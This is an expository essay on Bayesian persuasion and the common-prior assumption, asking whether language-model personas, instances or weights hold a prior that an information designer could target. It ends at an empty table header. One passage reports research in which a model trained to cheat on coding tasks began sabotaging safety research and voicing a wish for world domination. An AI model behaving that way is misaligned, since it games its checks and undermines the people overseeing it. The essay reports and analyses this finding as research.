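# Priors, personas and the common-prior assumption in language models

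## Bayesian persuasion and the prior it depends on

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model in which one party influences another's decision by choosing what the other will learn. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, distinguish persuasion, which changes only what a person believes, from incentives such as payments and threats, which change what she stands to gain from an act. The party that chooses the information is the designer (the "sender" in economics papers), and the party that sees it and then acts is the receiver. When the receiver is an AI system, the same idea gives persuasion-based control, which steers the system through the information it gets without changing its payoffs or trained weights.

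The state is a fact that matters for the decision and is unknown at the start. The receiver's prior is the set of probabilities it gives the possible states before the designer's information arrives, and its posterior is the revised set it holds afterwards. The designer announces an information policy, a rule that fixes how likely each signal is in each state, and must then pass on whatever signal the rule produces. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a survey of the field, gives the order of moves: the designer chooses the policy, the receiver sees it, chance draws the state from the prior and then a signal according to the policy, and the receiver sees the signal and acts.

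### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow use a courtroom as their example. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor and the judge both take that figure as their prior. The judge gets a utility of 1 from a just verdict and 0 from an unjust one, so she convicts when her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she convicts.) The prosecutor gets 1 from every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result.

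With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, since 0.3 is below her threshold. With a perfect investigation she convicts the guilty and nobody else, 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that is deliberately blurred. It returns one of two results, "g" (points to guilt) or "i" (points to innocence). Every guilty defendant gets a "g". An innocent defendant gets a "g" with probability 3/7 and an "i" with probability 4/7. Bayes' rule then gives the judge's posteriors:

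P(g) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6

P(guilty | g) = (0.3 × 1) / 0.6 = 0.5

P(i) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4

P(guilty | i) = (0.3 × 0) / 0.4 = 0

Of 100 defendants, the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent get the result "g". The judge knows that half of these 60 defendants are innocent, and convicts them all.

The 3/7 comes from the prior. Suppose the investigation returns "g" for a share q of innocent defendants. The posterior probability of guilt after "g" is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q), which is at least 0.5 only if 0.7q is no more than 0.3, so q can be at most 3/7. The prosecutor chooses q = 3/7 to get as many convictions as possible. He also has no reason to let a guilty defendant get an "i", because returning "g" instead would produce more convictions and make "g" more convincing.

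Nobody deceives the judge. She knows the policy, knows that the prosecutor chose it to maximise convictions, and does the arithmetic correctly. But the information leaves her no better off. Acquitting everyone would have given her the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, and she also gets 70 right under the prosecutor's policy (all 40 acquittals and half of the 60 convictions). A judge whose prior was even slightly below 0.3 would acquit on the same "g".

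### Bayes plausibility and the designer's best payoff

A rational receiver cannot expect, on average, to be moved in a particular direction. If she did expect it, she should have moved already. Kamenica and Gentzkow turn this into a condition called Bayes plausibility: the posteriors, each weighted by how likely it is to arise, must average to the prior. Write μ₀ for the prior, μ for a posterior and τ(μ) for the probability that the policy leads to that posterior. Then

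Σ τ(μ) · μ = μ₀

and in the courtroom

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

They also prove the converse, which does most of the work. Any set of posteriors that averages to the prior is one that some policy can produce, so the designer can forget about tests and witnesses for a while and choose directly among spreads of belief. Once it has picked a spread, a formula gives back the policy. The probability of sending signal s in state ω is

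π(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) · τ(μₛ) / μ₀(ω)

where μₛ is the posterior that signal s should leave behind. For "g" and an innocent defendant this comes to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, which is 3/7 again. The prior sits in the denominator. A designer who wants to leave a receiver at 0.5 cannot work out which signals to send, or how often, without first knowing where the receiver starts. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) makes the same point about its own setting, where the direct route through target posteriors closes once the prior is unknown.

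The designer finds the best spread by concavification, which starts with a graph of the designer's expected payoff against the receiver's posterior, μ. For the prosecutor, this payoff is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. If a policy splits the prior into two posteriors, its expected payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the graph's points at those posteriors. The best achievable payoff is therefore the height at the prior of the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upward) lying on or above the graph. For the prosecutor, this curve rises as 2μ up to 0.5 and stays at 1 afterwards. At a prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, the 60 percent found above. If both parties had started at 0.1, the most he could get would be 20 percent.

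If the designer's payoff is already concave in the receiver's belief, it equals its own concave closure and revealing nothing is optimal, while a convex payoff makes full disclosure optimal. The use of concave closures predates the Bayesian persuasion model. Kamenica traces it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who developed it in the 1960s while working for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that American negotiating tactics might reveal the nature of the country's arsenal.

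### What the result assumes of the receiver

The 60 percent rests on six assumptions about the judge, or about what the prosecutor knows of her.

1. She has a prior, a single probability distribution over the states that is in place before the signal arrives.
2. The designer knows that prior.
3. The designer holds the same prior.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule.
5. Her preferences stay fixed, and the designer knows them.
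6. She believes the announced policy.

The courtroom story uses the single number 0.3 for all of the first three, but they can fail separately. For example, a designer may know the receiver's prior but hold a different one itself, a case that Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara worked out in 2016. Kamenica reports that concavification still works in this case, because the designer can convert any posterior of the receiver's into the posterior it would itself hold after the same signal.

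The designer may also not know the receiver's prior. Svetlana Kosterina studied a designer who knows only a set of priors that contains the receiver's. As *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (2023) summarizes her model, the designer judges each policy by how it would do against the worst prior in the set. Other researchers let the designer learn by repetition. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) describes a line of work in which an algorithm starts with no knowledge of the prior and still achieves "sublinear regret", meaning that its average loss per round, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* shows that the search can be simple with two states and two actions. The designer always sends the "high" signal in the state where it helps, sends it with some probability m in the other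 state, and looks for the value of m at which the receiver stops responding. In the courtroom example that value is 3/7, which a prosecutor could find by trial and error without knowing the prior of 0.3.

This search works because the receiver's prior in that model, though unknown, stays the same from round to round. Kosterina's receiver also has a prior, but the designer knows only that it belongs to a set. Both models drop the assumption that the designer knows the prior. Dropping the prior itself would be a larger step, because Bayes' rule must start from the same number whichever signal arrives. The calculation above uses 0.3 after both "g" and "i". If the judge started from 0.3 after a "g" and from another number after an "i", the average of her posteriors would have no single prior to equal, and there would be no point on the curve at which to read off the designer's payoff.

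Two people can share a prior and still have different information. Kamenica and Gentzkow allow for a judge who shares the prosecutor's prior and then privately sees some evidence of her own. The prosecutor can no longer predict her action from his signal alone, but the method still works because he can average over what she might have seen. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a harder case, in which the designer has to learn how the receiver's outside source behaves, but it still assumes that the source is fixed.

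A common prior is easiest to defend when it is a base rate that anyone can look up. In one of Kamenica's examples, a fixed number of police officers are spread over a known number of miles of road, so a driver's prior for meeting one on a given mile is the ratio of officers to miles. Kamenica, Kim and Zapechelnyuk (2021), in *Bayesian persuasion and information design*, find a common prior implausible for individual voters or consumers. They also question whether people follow Bayes' rule, and ask whether they might instead behave like classical statisticians or choose according to the worst case. Either would leave the designer without an ordinary prior to work from.

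Even mild departures from Bayes' rule can make persuasion much less effective. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, the receiver's belief ends up somewhere between its prior and the correct posterior. A judge who moves only halfway goes from 0.3 to 0.4 after the prosecutor's "g" and acquits, so the policy that was optimal for a Bayesian judge convicts nobody. To bring her to 0.5, the prosecutor needs a correct posterior of 0.7, and he can then convict at most about 43 percent of defendants.

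*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) lists the sender's perfect knowledge of the receiver's utility among the model's fundamental assumptions, and says it may be too strong in practice. The courtroom threshold of 0.5 depends on the judge's utility. A judge who minded convicting the innocent more than acquitting the guilty would need a higher posterior to convict, and the prosecutor would have to redesign his investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow also rule out any influence on payoffs, so the signal can work only through the receiver's beliefs.

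The receiver usually believes that the designer followed the policy because some institution backs it. In court, this is the duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused, which the United States Supreme Court laid down in *Brady v. Maryland*; in medicine, it is the public registration of a trial before it enrols anyone. Without such backing, the receiver cannot be sure that the designer followed the policy. The prosecutor's policy is randomised, and Kamenica and colleagues point out that such policies are especially hard to check, because an inspector who sees one permitted message cannot tell whether chance or the designer picked it.

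### What a language model is

A language model is a system that gives probabilities for what comes next in a text. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write it as a conditional distribution,

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

where each w is a token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) and the distribution covers the possible next tokens given all the earlier ones. To produce a reply, the system draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

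A model's context is the text it conditions on, including the conversation so far and the model's own earlier output. A base model has gone through only pre-training, in which it learns to predict how the documents in a very large collection continue. Post-training is the later phase in which developers adjust the model's parameters to bring its replies in dialogue closer to what they want. A system prompt is text that the developer places at the start of the context, normally hidden from the user, to set the scene and describe the role the model should play.

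By default, that part is a character called the Assistant. In an early, since superseded version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) noted that language models can continue any input, but that its own models had been fine-tuned on conversations and were meant to play only one participant in them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that a base model can do a rough version of this job without post-training. They cite a 2021 experiment in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, without changing the model's parameters. The added text made helpful replies the most probable continuation, which Marks and colleagues describe as conditioning in the ordinary sense of probability theory.

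Shanahan and colleagues observe that the opening description of a character is necessarily short and that the conversation then extends or overwrites it. A user can therefore lead the system, sometimes without meaning to, into a role quite unlike the one its developers intended. "Role" is their term, but "persona" is now more common. It means a character with apparent beliefs and aims of its own that the model enacts in a given context.

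If a language model takes the judge's place, the prosecutor's report reaches it as tokens in the context, along with the system prompt and everything else. The report gives a human judge evidence about the defendant, but it doesn't change her prior of 0.3 or her dislike of unjust verdicts. For the model, the report is also part of the text that determines which character speaks next. A dry laboratory finding might leave a careful judge in place, while the same finding written like a crime novel might bring on a character who thinks most defendants are guilty. The designer's formula still needs a single number for the μ₀ in its denominator, but it is unclear what that number should be when the text that carries the signal can also change who is answering.

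## What the simulator and persona views say about who holds beliefs

A prior must belong to something that exists before the signal arrives and remains to update it afterwards. In the courtroom, that is the judge. With a language model, it could be the trained network, the conversation in progress or the character that speaks, and the main accounts of these systems differ on which one holds beliefs.

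### Simulators and simulacra

The simulator view takes its name from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus that Shanahan and colleagues drew on for their account of role play. *Simulators* argues that training a network to predict text produces a simulator, a general rule for continuing text, rather than an agent with one set of aims. The rule can generate any number of characters, which janus calls simulacra. A simulator is like the laws of physics, which govern both people who want things and rocks that don't, but have no wishes themselves. It can write both sides of a quarrel between an astronomer and a man who thinks the Earth is flat. A belief about the Earth's shape would belong to one of the two characters, and the simulator would only supply the next words of each.

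Shanahan and colleagues define the simulator as the base model together with the procedure that draws tokens from it and a user interface. They say it has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". A simulacrum can appear to have them, to the extent that it convincingly plays a character who does. They also reject the idea that a user who coaxes a chatbot into threats or abuse has uncovered what the base model is really like, because they think the base model has no true voice.

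Suppose developers froze a model's weights before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and the model cannot look anything up or find out the date. A user asks who the champions are, and it names France, the winners in 2018. A person who gave this answer would hold a false belief in good faith. Shanahan and colleagues instead explain the model's answer as role play, in which it says what a well-informed speaker would have said in 2018.

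Shanahan and colleagues think improvised theatre is a closer comparison than scripted acting, because an actor with a script usually knows the part before the play starts. The system keeps a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, which they call a superposition, and narrows it as the conversation goes on.

### The game of twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it. Shanahan and colleagues expect a chatbot to make up each answer on the spot so that it fits the earlier ones, so at any moment the object could be anything the answers have not ruled out. They propose a check in which the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then has the system generate that reply again. Sometimes the system will name a different object that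 also fits all the answers, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

In the game, the character claims to know the object, so it assigns probability 1 to that object and 0 to the rest, but the system that writes the character's lines spreads probability over many objects. Shanahan and colleagues use the secret object as an analogy for the role itself, which the system also never fully fixes.

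Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, turned a game of this kind into an experiment in which one model chose an item and another tried to guess it. The researchers gave the choosing model a list of ten numbers between 0 and 99, or of ten entities from various categories, and told it to pick one secretly. After each question and answer, they copied the conversation into a side branch and asked the model there which item it had picked. The main game continued without this exchange, so the model's reply could not affect its later answers. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, ByteDance's Seed-1.6, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the last three also in versions that reason before they answer. Where they could, they switched off random sampling in the choosing model.

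The drift rate is the share of turns on which the reported choice changed.

| Choosing model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | 33% |

The model's choice changed during at least 94 percent of games in every setting for which Luo and colleagues give a figure. The guesser often could not have noticed. GPT-4o's reported choice changed in every game of both kinds, but a second model that checked its yes-or-no answers found no contradictions. DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning contradicted itself in 81 percent of the number games, so some of its changes may simply be errors.

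The drift rate exaggerates how far these models are from having one fixed distribution. Suppose a model began with set probabilities for the ten numbers and only removed the numbers that each answer excluded. Its favourite would still change whenever an answer excluded it, and Luo and colleagues count those changes as drift. But for such a model to reach Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 100 percent, every answer would have to exclude the current favourite, which is hard to believe. The probe also records only what a model writes when asked, not its internal activity. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

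Shanahan and colleagues note an easy remedy: have the system write the object down in a monologue hidden from the user. Luo and colleagues also report drift unless the context contains the choice. Their reasoning models drifted anyway, but a hidden note can help only while it stays in the context. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, to keep the distribution it had given at the first probe. Its drift rate in the number game fell from 37 to 14 percent, but its choice still changed at least once in 95 percent of games.

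A model may still have stable beliefs about the world. The model invents the secret object in the game, whereas a defendant's guilt is settled before anyone asks about it. But the game does suggest that there may be no fact about what a model "had in mind" before a signal, unless the context records it.

### The persona selection model

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. Marks and colleagues apply a similar picture to the assistants people use, and call it the persona selection model. Pre-training teaches a network to simulate the people, fictional characters and robots in its training text. Post-training then selects one of these personas, the Assistant, and fills in its character, for instance by making it more knowledgeable and helpful. These changes stay roughly within the range of personas the network had already learned, so the Assistant remains an enacted character.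 Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as it does Hamlet's, and they treat whether the AI system itself resembles a human as a separate question.

Marks and colleagues' main evidence is that training a model on one behaviour can change its other behaviours. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to sabotage safety research and to express a desire for world domination. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a person who cheats may well be subversive or malicious in other ways, and training on cheating makes the Assistant more like that person. When the researchers explicitly asked for cheating during training, cheating no longer suggested a bad character, and the wider effect disappeared.

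The persona view attributes beliefs to a more stable holder than the simulator view does. A base model can take on almost any character, while a post-trained model returns by default to one, the Assistant, whose views a designer might study in advance. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the persona view is. Post-training might also give the network goals beyond producing plausible text, and agency that belongs to none of its characters. In that case, a designer who knew the Assistant's prior exactly could still misjudge the system. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how long the view will remain accurate. A network learns its personas in pre-training, so longer and more intensive post-training might make it less persona-like. Developers expanded post-training substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues expect this to continue.

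### Candidate holders of a belief

Philosophers have taken up the same question as a problem of individuation, that is, of deciding which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to one mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the proposals and add two of their own. Five candidates matter here:

- The model is the function that the architecture and weights define. It is the same in every conversation.
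- The instance is the model together with one particular context, whatever hardware runs it. (Beckmann and Butlin call it a virtual instance.)
- The thread is a series of instances, possibly of different models, that take over one conversation from each other.
- The persona within an instance is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active.
- The persona across instances is a single persona wherever a given model enacts it.

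Hardware is a weaker candidate, because one chip can serve many conversations at once and one conversation can move between data centres.

The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), ascribes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to these systems, which leaves open whether they are beliefs and desires in the full sense. Beckmann and Butlin list his five tests for what a user is talking to. The candidate should do the processing it seems to do, last through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, really have the ones it appears to have, and form a single system. The model does badly on these tests because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation and behaves too differently across contexts. Chalmers chooses the thread, because a service may switch from a standard model to a reasoning model mid-conversation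 and he wants the other party to survive the change. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his comparison with an online shopping cart, which runs on many machines around the world.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well enough. The ascribed beliefs and desires should be coherent and fairly simple, and ascribing them should not involve dividing the system into needlessly small parts. Goldstein and Lederman find that the model as a whole fails this test, and they ascribe beliefs and desires to instances instead. They argue that an instance tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and takes its other goals from the prompt.

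Jonathan Birch (2025) rejects all of these candidates. A model produces each token in a separate pass through the network, and he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass with the next. He considers this too weak a connection for anyone to persist through the conversation, and calls the impression of a lasting partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

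Beckmann and Butlin answer that much more passes from token to token. As the network processes each token, it stores vectors encoding what it has computed there, and at later tokens it retrieves those relevant to the next prediction. Beckmann and Butlin call these links attention streams. At the 101st token, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 of them (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions). Some streams carry something like a plan. When Claude had to rhyme with a line about grabbing a carrot, an internal feature for "rabbit" was active before the new line began, and the streams carried it forward until the line ended on that word.

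Still, the transcript and the weights are enough to rebuild all of this. Services routinely do so when a conversation moves to a new server, and Beckmann and Butlin say the result is nearly identical. The dispute with Birch therefore matters less for questions about priors than for questions about minds, because the same weights and text give almost exactly the same probabilities whether or not anyone persists through the conversation. Birch would deny that one thing held the prior and then the posterior, but the two probabilities could still be related as Bayes' rule requires.

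Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Chalmers about cases where the model changes during a conversation. The new model cannot use the old one's stored vectors. It rereads the transcript with its own weights, and may end the line on "habit" instead of "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, so they prefer the instance to the thread as the candidate for the mind.

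Beckmann and Butlin's own two candidates depend on personas being distinct enough to recognise again. They cite an experiment in which Lu and colleagues prompted three open models to play 275 characters and compared the internal activity. In Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation, and the main one ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to ghosts and demons. This shows that personas vary along few dimensions, but not that they fall into distinct groups. Beckmann and Butlin have only partial evidence for such groups, which points to three stable personas: the Assistant, an "evil" persona that narrow fine-tuning can bring out, and Aura, Chalmers's name for the supposedly conscious entity that some users believe they have awakened in a chatbot.

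They also ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B. In one, they edited the vectors stored for the model's own earlier replies in a conversation that had drifted towards Aura, leaving the text unchanged. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the edit and a "language model" every time after it. So the current persona comes at least partly from stored traces of the earlier one. The other experiment suggested that the persona is active only while the model writes. While the model reads the user's words, the same internal direction seems to represent the user instead.

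Beckmann and Butlin do not choose between the instance view and the two persona views. After an iron rod went through his head, the railway worker Phineas Gage had a radically different personality, but most people would say he was still the same man. By analogy, an instance could survive a change of persona, especially since the new persona can still draw on what the network stored under the old one. An advantage of the persona views is that their minds are coherent, which makes their behavior easier to predict. But a persona across instances lacks memory, since nothing passes from one conversation to another.

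### What "its prior" would mean for each

These philosophers are concerned with minds, not with persuasion, but the choice of holder also decides what counts as coming before the signal.

| Holder | What comes before the signal | Priors for one set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training | One |
| Instance | Training and the context so far | One for each context |
| Thread | Training and the conversation so far, including what other models wrote | One for each conversation, until another model takes over |
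| Persona within an instance | The same as for the instance, but only while this persona lasts | One for each stretch under one persona |
| Persona across instances | Training; each conversation then counts as new information | One for each persona |

It is hard to identify a single prior for the model, even though the model seems the simplest choice of belief holder. With an empty context, a network gives probabilities for how a document might begin, but not for whether a defendant is guilty. To get a probability of guilt, someone has to ask, and the wording of the question is already a context. The model's prior would have to be either an average over many contexts or the answer to one privileged question, and nothing in the weights determines which.

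An instance includes its context, so a designer could copy the conversation, stop just before the signal and ask for a probability, much as Luo and colleagues did with their side branches. The answer may or may not be trustworthy as a belief. A drawback of treating the instance as the holder of beliefs is that any change to the system prompt creates another instance, perhaps with another prior.

A thread's prior can also change without any new evidence. Suppose the prosecutor's model judge starts with a prior of 0.3, and the service then switches to a model that would give 0.4 on the same transcript. The prosecutor's "g" now produces a posterior of about 0.61 instead of 0.5, and the posteriors average to 0.4. Both models may follow Bayes' rule perfectly, but the prosecutor designed his investigation for a judge with a prior of 0.3.

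If the holder of a belief is a persona within an instance, a signal may replace that persona instead of updating its belief. When a lurid report causes the model to switch from a careful judge to a character who presumes guilt, the prior of 0.3 belonged to the judge and the posterior belongs to the new character, so nobody has updated. There is also some doubt about who receives the signal if the persona is inactive while the model reads. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a persona can count as present throughout, because the model is ready to return to it as soon as it writes again.

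A persona that spans instances comes closest to the common prior that economists usually assume. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who tell two instances of a persona, Aura, incompatible things about recent events. Each instance believes what it was told, and Beckmann and Butlin compare this to one person whose beliefs differ over time because of different experiences. In the terms used in models of persuasion, Aura would have one prior and two sets of private information. This works only if the network has separate personas that recur across conversations.

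### The Assistant, Aristotle and the Sun

Suppose a user asks the same set of weights in two conversations whether the Sun orbits the Earth. In one, the Assistant answers. In the other, the system prompt tells the model to reply as Aristotle, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Suppose the Assistant gives the claim a probability of 0.01 and Aristotle gives it 0.99. Both then receive a report of observations that are 99 times as likely if the Earth orbits the Sun as if the Sun orbits the Earth. By Bayes' rule, Aristotle's probability falls to 0.5 and the Assistant's to about 0.0001.

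If the model holds the beliefs, both answers have to come from one prior. Averaging the two speakers' priors would give 0.108 if Aristotle spoke in one conversation out of ten, but neither speaker has that prior, so a designer who used it would be wrong about both.

If each instance holds its own beliefs, the two conversations are easy to explain, because each instance has one prior. It is harder to explain what happens when a user talks to the Assistant for a while and then writes "now answer as Aristotle". The same instance's probability jumps from 0.01 to 0.99, although it has learned nothing about the Sun. The same jump occurs if the thread holds the beliefs. If a persona within the instance holds them, no holder's probability jumps, because the 0.01 belongs to the Assistant persona and the 0.99 to the Aristotle persona that replaced it.

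The remaining option is that a single Aristotle, with a prior of 0.99, recurs in every conversation that calls for him. Beckmann and Butlin would probably not accept this. They reserve "persona" for a stable profile that the model can return to, and they treat Charles Darwin as a mere role, partly because experiments found that a model's internal representation of truth stayed largely intact when it played historical roles convincingly. Aristotle would then be a role with a prior of 0.99, played by an Assistant whose own prior is still 0.01. A designer would need the 0.99 to change Aristotle's next line and the 0.01 to predict what the system will do after it drops the role.

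## Whether the model's distribution over text is a prior about the world

The Assistant's 0.01 and Aristotle's 0.99 come from the same weights, so a defender of the common-prior assumption can argue that both speakers start from the probability distribution the network learned in pre-training. On this view, they differ only because one conversation opens with an instruction to reply as Aristotle. The instruction counts as information, and each speaker's number is a conditional probability.

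*Simulators* gives her some support. Although janus denies that a simulator is an agent, the essay describes the training objective as Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* goes further and suggests viewing a generative model as sampling from all possible universes, with a bias towards simple universes and after updating on the training data. A prior over universes would imply a prior for every fact, including a defendant's guilt, so the designer would have a μ₀.

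Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Pre-training gives a language model one probability distribution over texts.
2. The model responds to a context by conditioning this distribution on it.
3. The probability of an answer as text is a probability that the answer is true.
4. So the model has one prior about the world, and each persona's beliefs follow from that prior and the persona's context.

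### One distribution over strings

The first premise is true almost by construction. Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) cites a theorem by which a model's next-token probabilities fix exactly one distribution over sequences. The theorem applies equally to a network with random weights, so the link between the distribution and real text comes from training. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. With unlimited data and capacity, a model that matches the source of the text exactly gets the lowest penalty.

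Real networks can depart systematically from the prior that is optimal for their training data. Aswadi and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on sequences from a limited number of tasks, such as linear regressions with different coefficients. A network trained on few tasks behaved as if no others existed, while one trained on many moved towards treating any coefficient as possible, although the narrower assumption was still optimal for its training data. At intermediate numbers of tasks, a network first approached the broad assumption and later the narrow one, so its implicit prior depended on how long training lasted.

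The second premise also holds for strings of tokens, since each next-token probability is a conditional probability of the whole distribution, but this guarantees less than a designer needs. Probability theory requires the chance of "yes" at a given position in a text to equal its average over everything that might come before that position, but it doesn't require that chance to be the same if the question comes earlier in the text. A Bayesian learner would meet this second condition, known as the martingale property, for data whose order carries no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found violations of it in models up to GPT-4 on simple synthetic tasks. However, *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's drift on multiple-choice questions mostly settled after about five repeated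 answers.

Two questions about the same fact can also have inconsistent answers in text. Different people tend to write "Is the defendant guilty?" and "Is the defendant innocent?", and the answers that follow may differ too. A perfect predictor of text could give "yes" a probability of 0.3 after the first question and "no" a probability of 0.5 after the second. Both predictions would be correct for text, but they are inconsistent as probabilities that the defendant is guilty.

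### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The best-known reason for treating a context as evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its context without changing its weights. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning.

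In their theory, a source produces each training document by first drawing a hidden "concept" from a prior and then generating text according to it. One concept might be the format of short biographies, which usually go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that fits this source exactly must work out the concept as it reads. Its prediction averages over the concepts that remain possible:

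p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

With personas in place of concepts, and a sum in place of the integral, this becomes the formula behind much talk of simulators:

P(answer | context) = Σ P(persona | context) × P(answer | persona, context)

where the sum runs over personas. The first factor is the weight of each persona given the text so far, and the second is the chance that this persona gives the answer.

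Prompts made of examples are unlikely as documents. Real biographies, for example, seldom go straight from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that a model's prediction still becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that the information each example gives about the concept outweighs the error the unusual format introduces. They then trained small networks on synthetic documents. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and in-context learning depended on the training data having hidden concepts.

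*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that their result holds under specified assumptions and isn't a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. Later experiments partly supported the result. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), sufficiently capable transformers track Bayesian predictions on the function families they trained on and on mixtures of those families, but depart from Bayes' rule outside them.

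Even if Xie and colleagues' theory is right about every prompt, its prior is over concepts. The lines about Einstein and Gandhi help the model infer that the text is a list of nationalities, but they aren't evidence about where Marie Curie came from. The defender of a single prior needs the third premise to get from the kind of document to the facts, and that premise can be false even if the first two are true.

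### The believer and the sceptic

Suppose a model's distribution contains two personas with equal weights. The believer gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and the sceptic gives it 0.1, and each says "yes" to the claim with a probability equal to its own. Then

P(yes) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Next comes a sentence that contains no evidence about the claim, perhaps a joke that sceptics like to make. A sceptic writes it with probability 0.8 and a believer with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule moves the weights to 0.2 for the believer and 0.8 for the sceptic, so

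P(yes | sentence) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If the sentence does not appear, the weights move the other way:

P(yes | no sentence) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The sentence appears half the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), and the average of 0.26 and 0.74 is 0.5.

The mixture has updated correctly about who is writing, but neither persona has updated about the claim. The believer still gives it a probability of 0.9 and the sceptic still gives it 0.1. A designer who tracked only the probability of "yes" would think this was an ideal receiver, because that probability starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.26 or 0.74, which satisfies Bayes plausibility exactly.

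So coherence at the level of text neither shows nor requires that anything has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.5 in the claim. The calculation used how often each persona says "yes" and how often each makes the joke, but did not use a probability that the claim is true. The same numbers would work if the claim were a matter of taste or meaningless.

Marks and colleagues describe a similar effect in a real model. After being trained to use archaic bird names, the model began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, giving the number of US states as 38. Old bird names are good evidence that the writer lived long ago, even though they are no evidence about the number of states. The experiment changed the model's weights, whereas the joke changes only the context, but Marks and colleagues' explanation has the same form as the calculation above.

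The defender can reply that a joke is an unfair test and that real evidence would move the mixture as it should, which is sometimes true. Suppose a laboratory report appears with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A single agent with a prior of 0.5 would move to 0.75. The believer would move from 0.9 to about 0.96, and the sceptic from 0.1 to 0.25. But the probability of "yes" also depends on what the report's presence suggests about the speaker.

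If the report appears in each persona's documents as often as that persona would expect (0.56 for the believer and 0.24 for the sceptic), the personas' weights become 0.7 and 0.3, and the probability of "yes" is 0.75, the same as for the single agent. If the report is equally common in both kinds of document, perhaps because a third party pasted it in, the weights stay equal and the probability of "yes" is only 0.61.

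| Text received | Weight on believer | Believer's probability | Sceptic's probability | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
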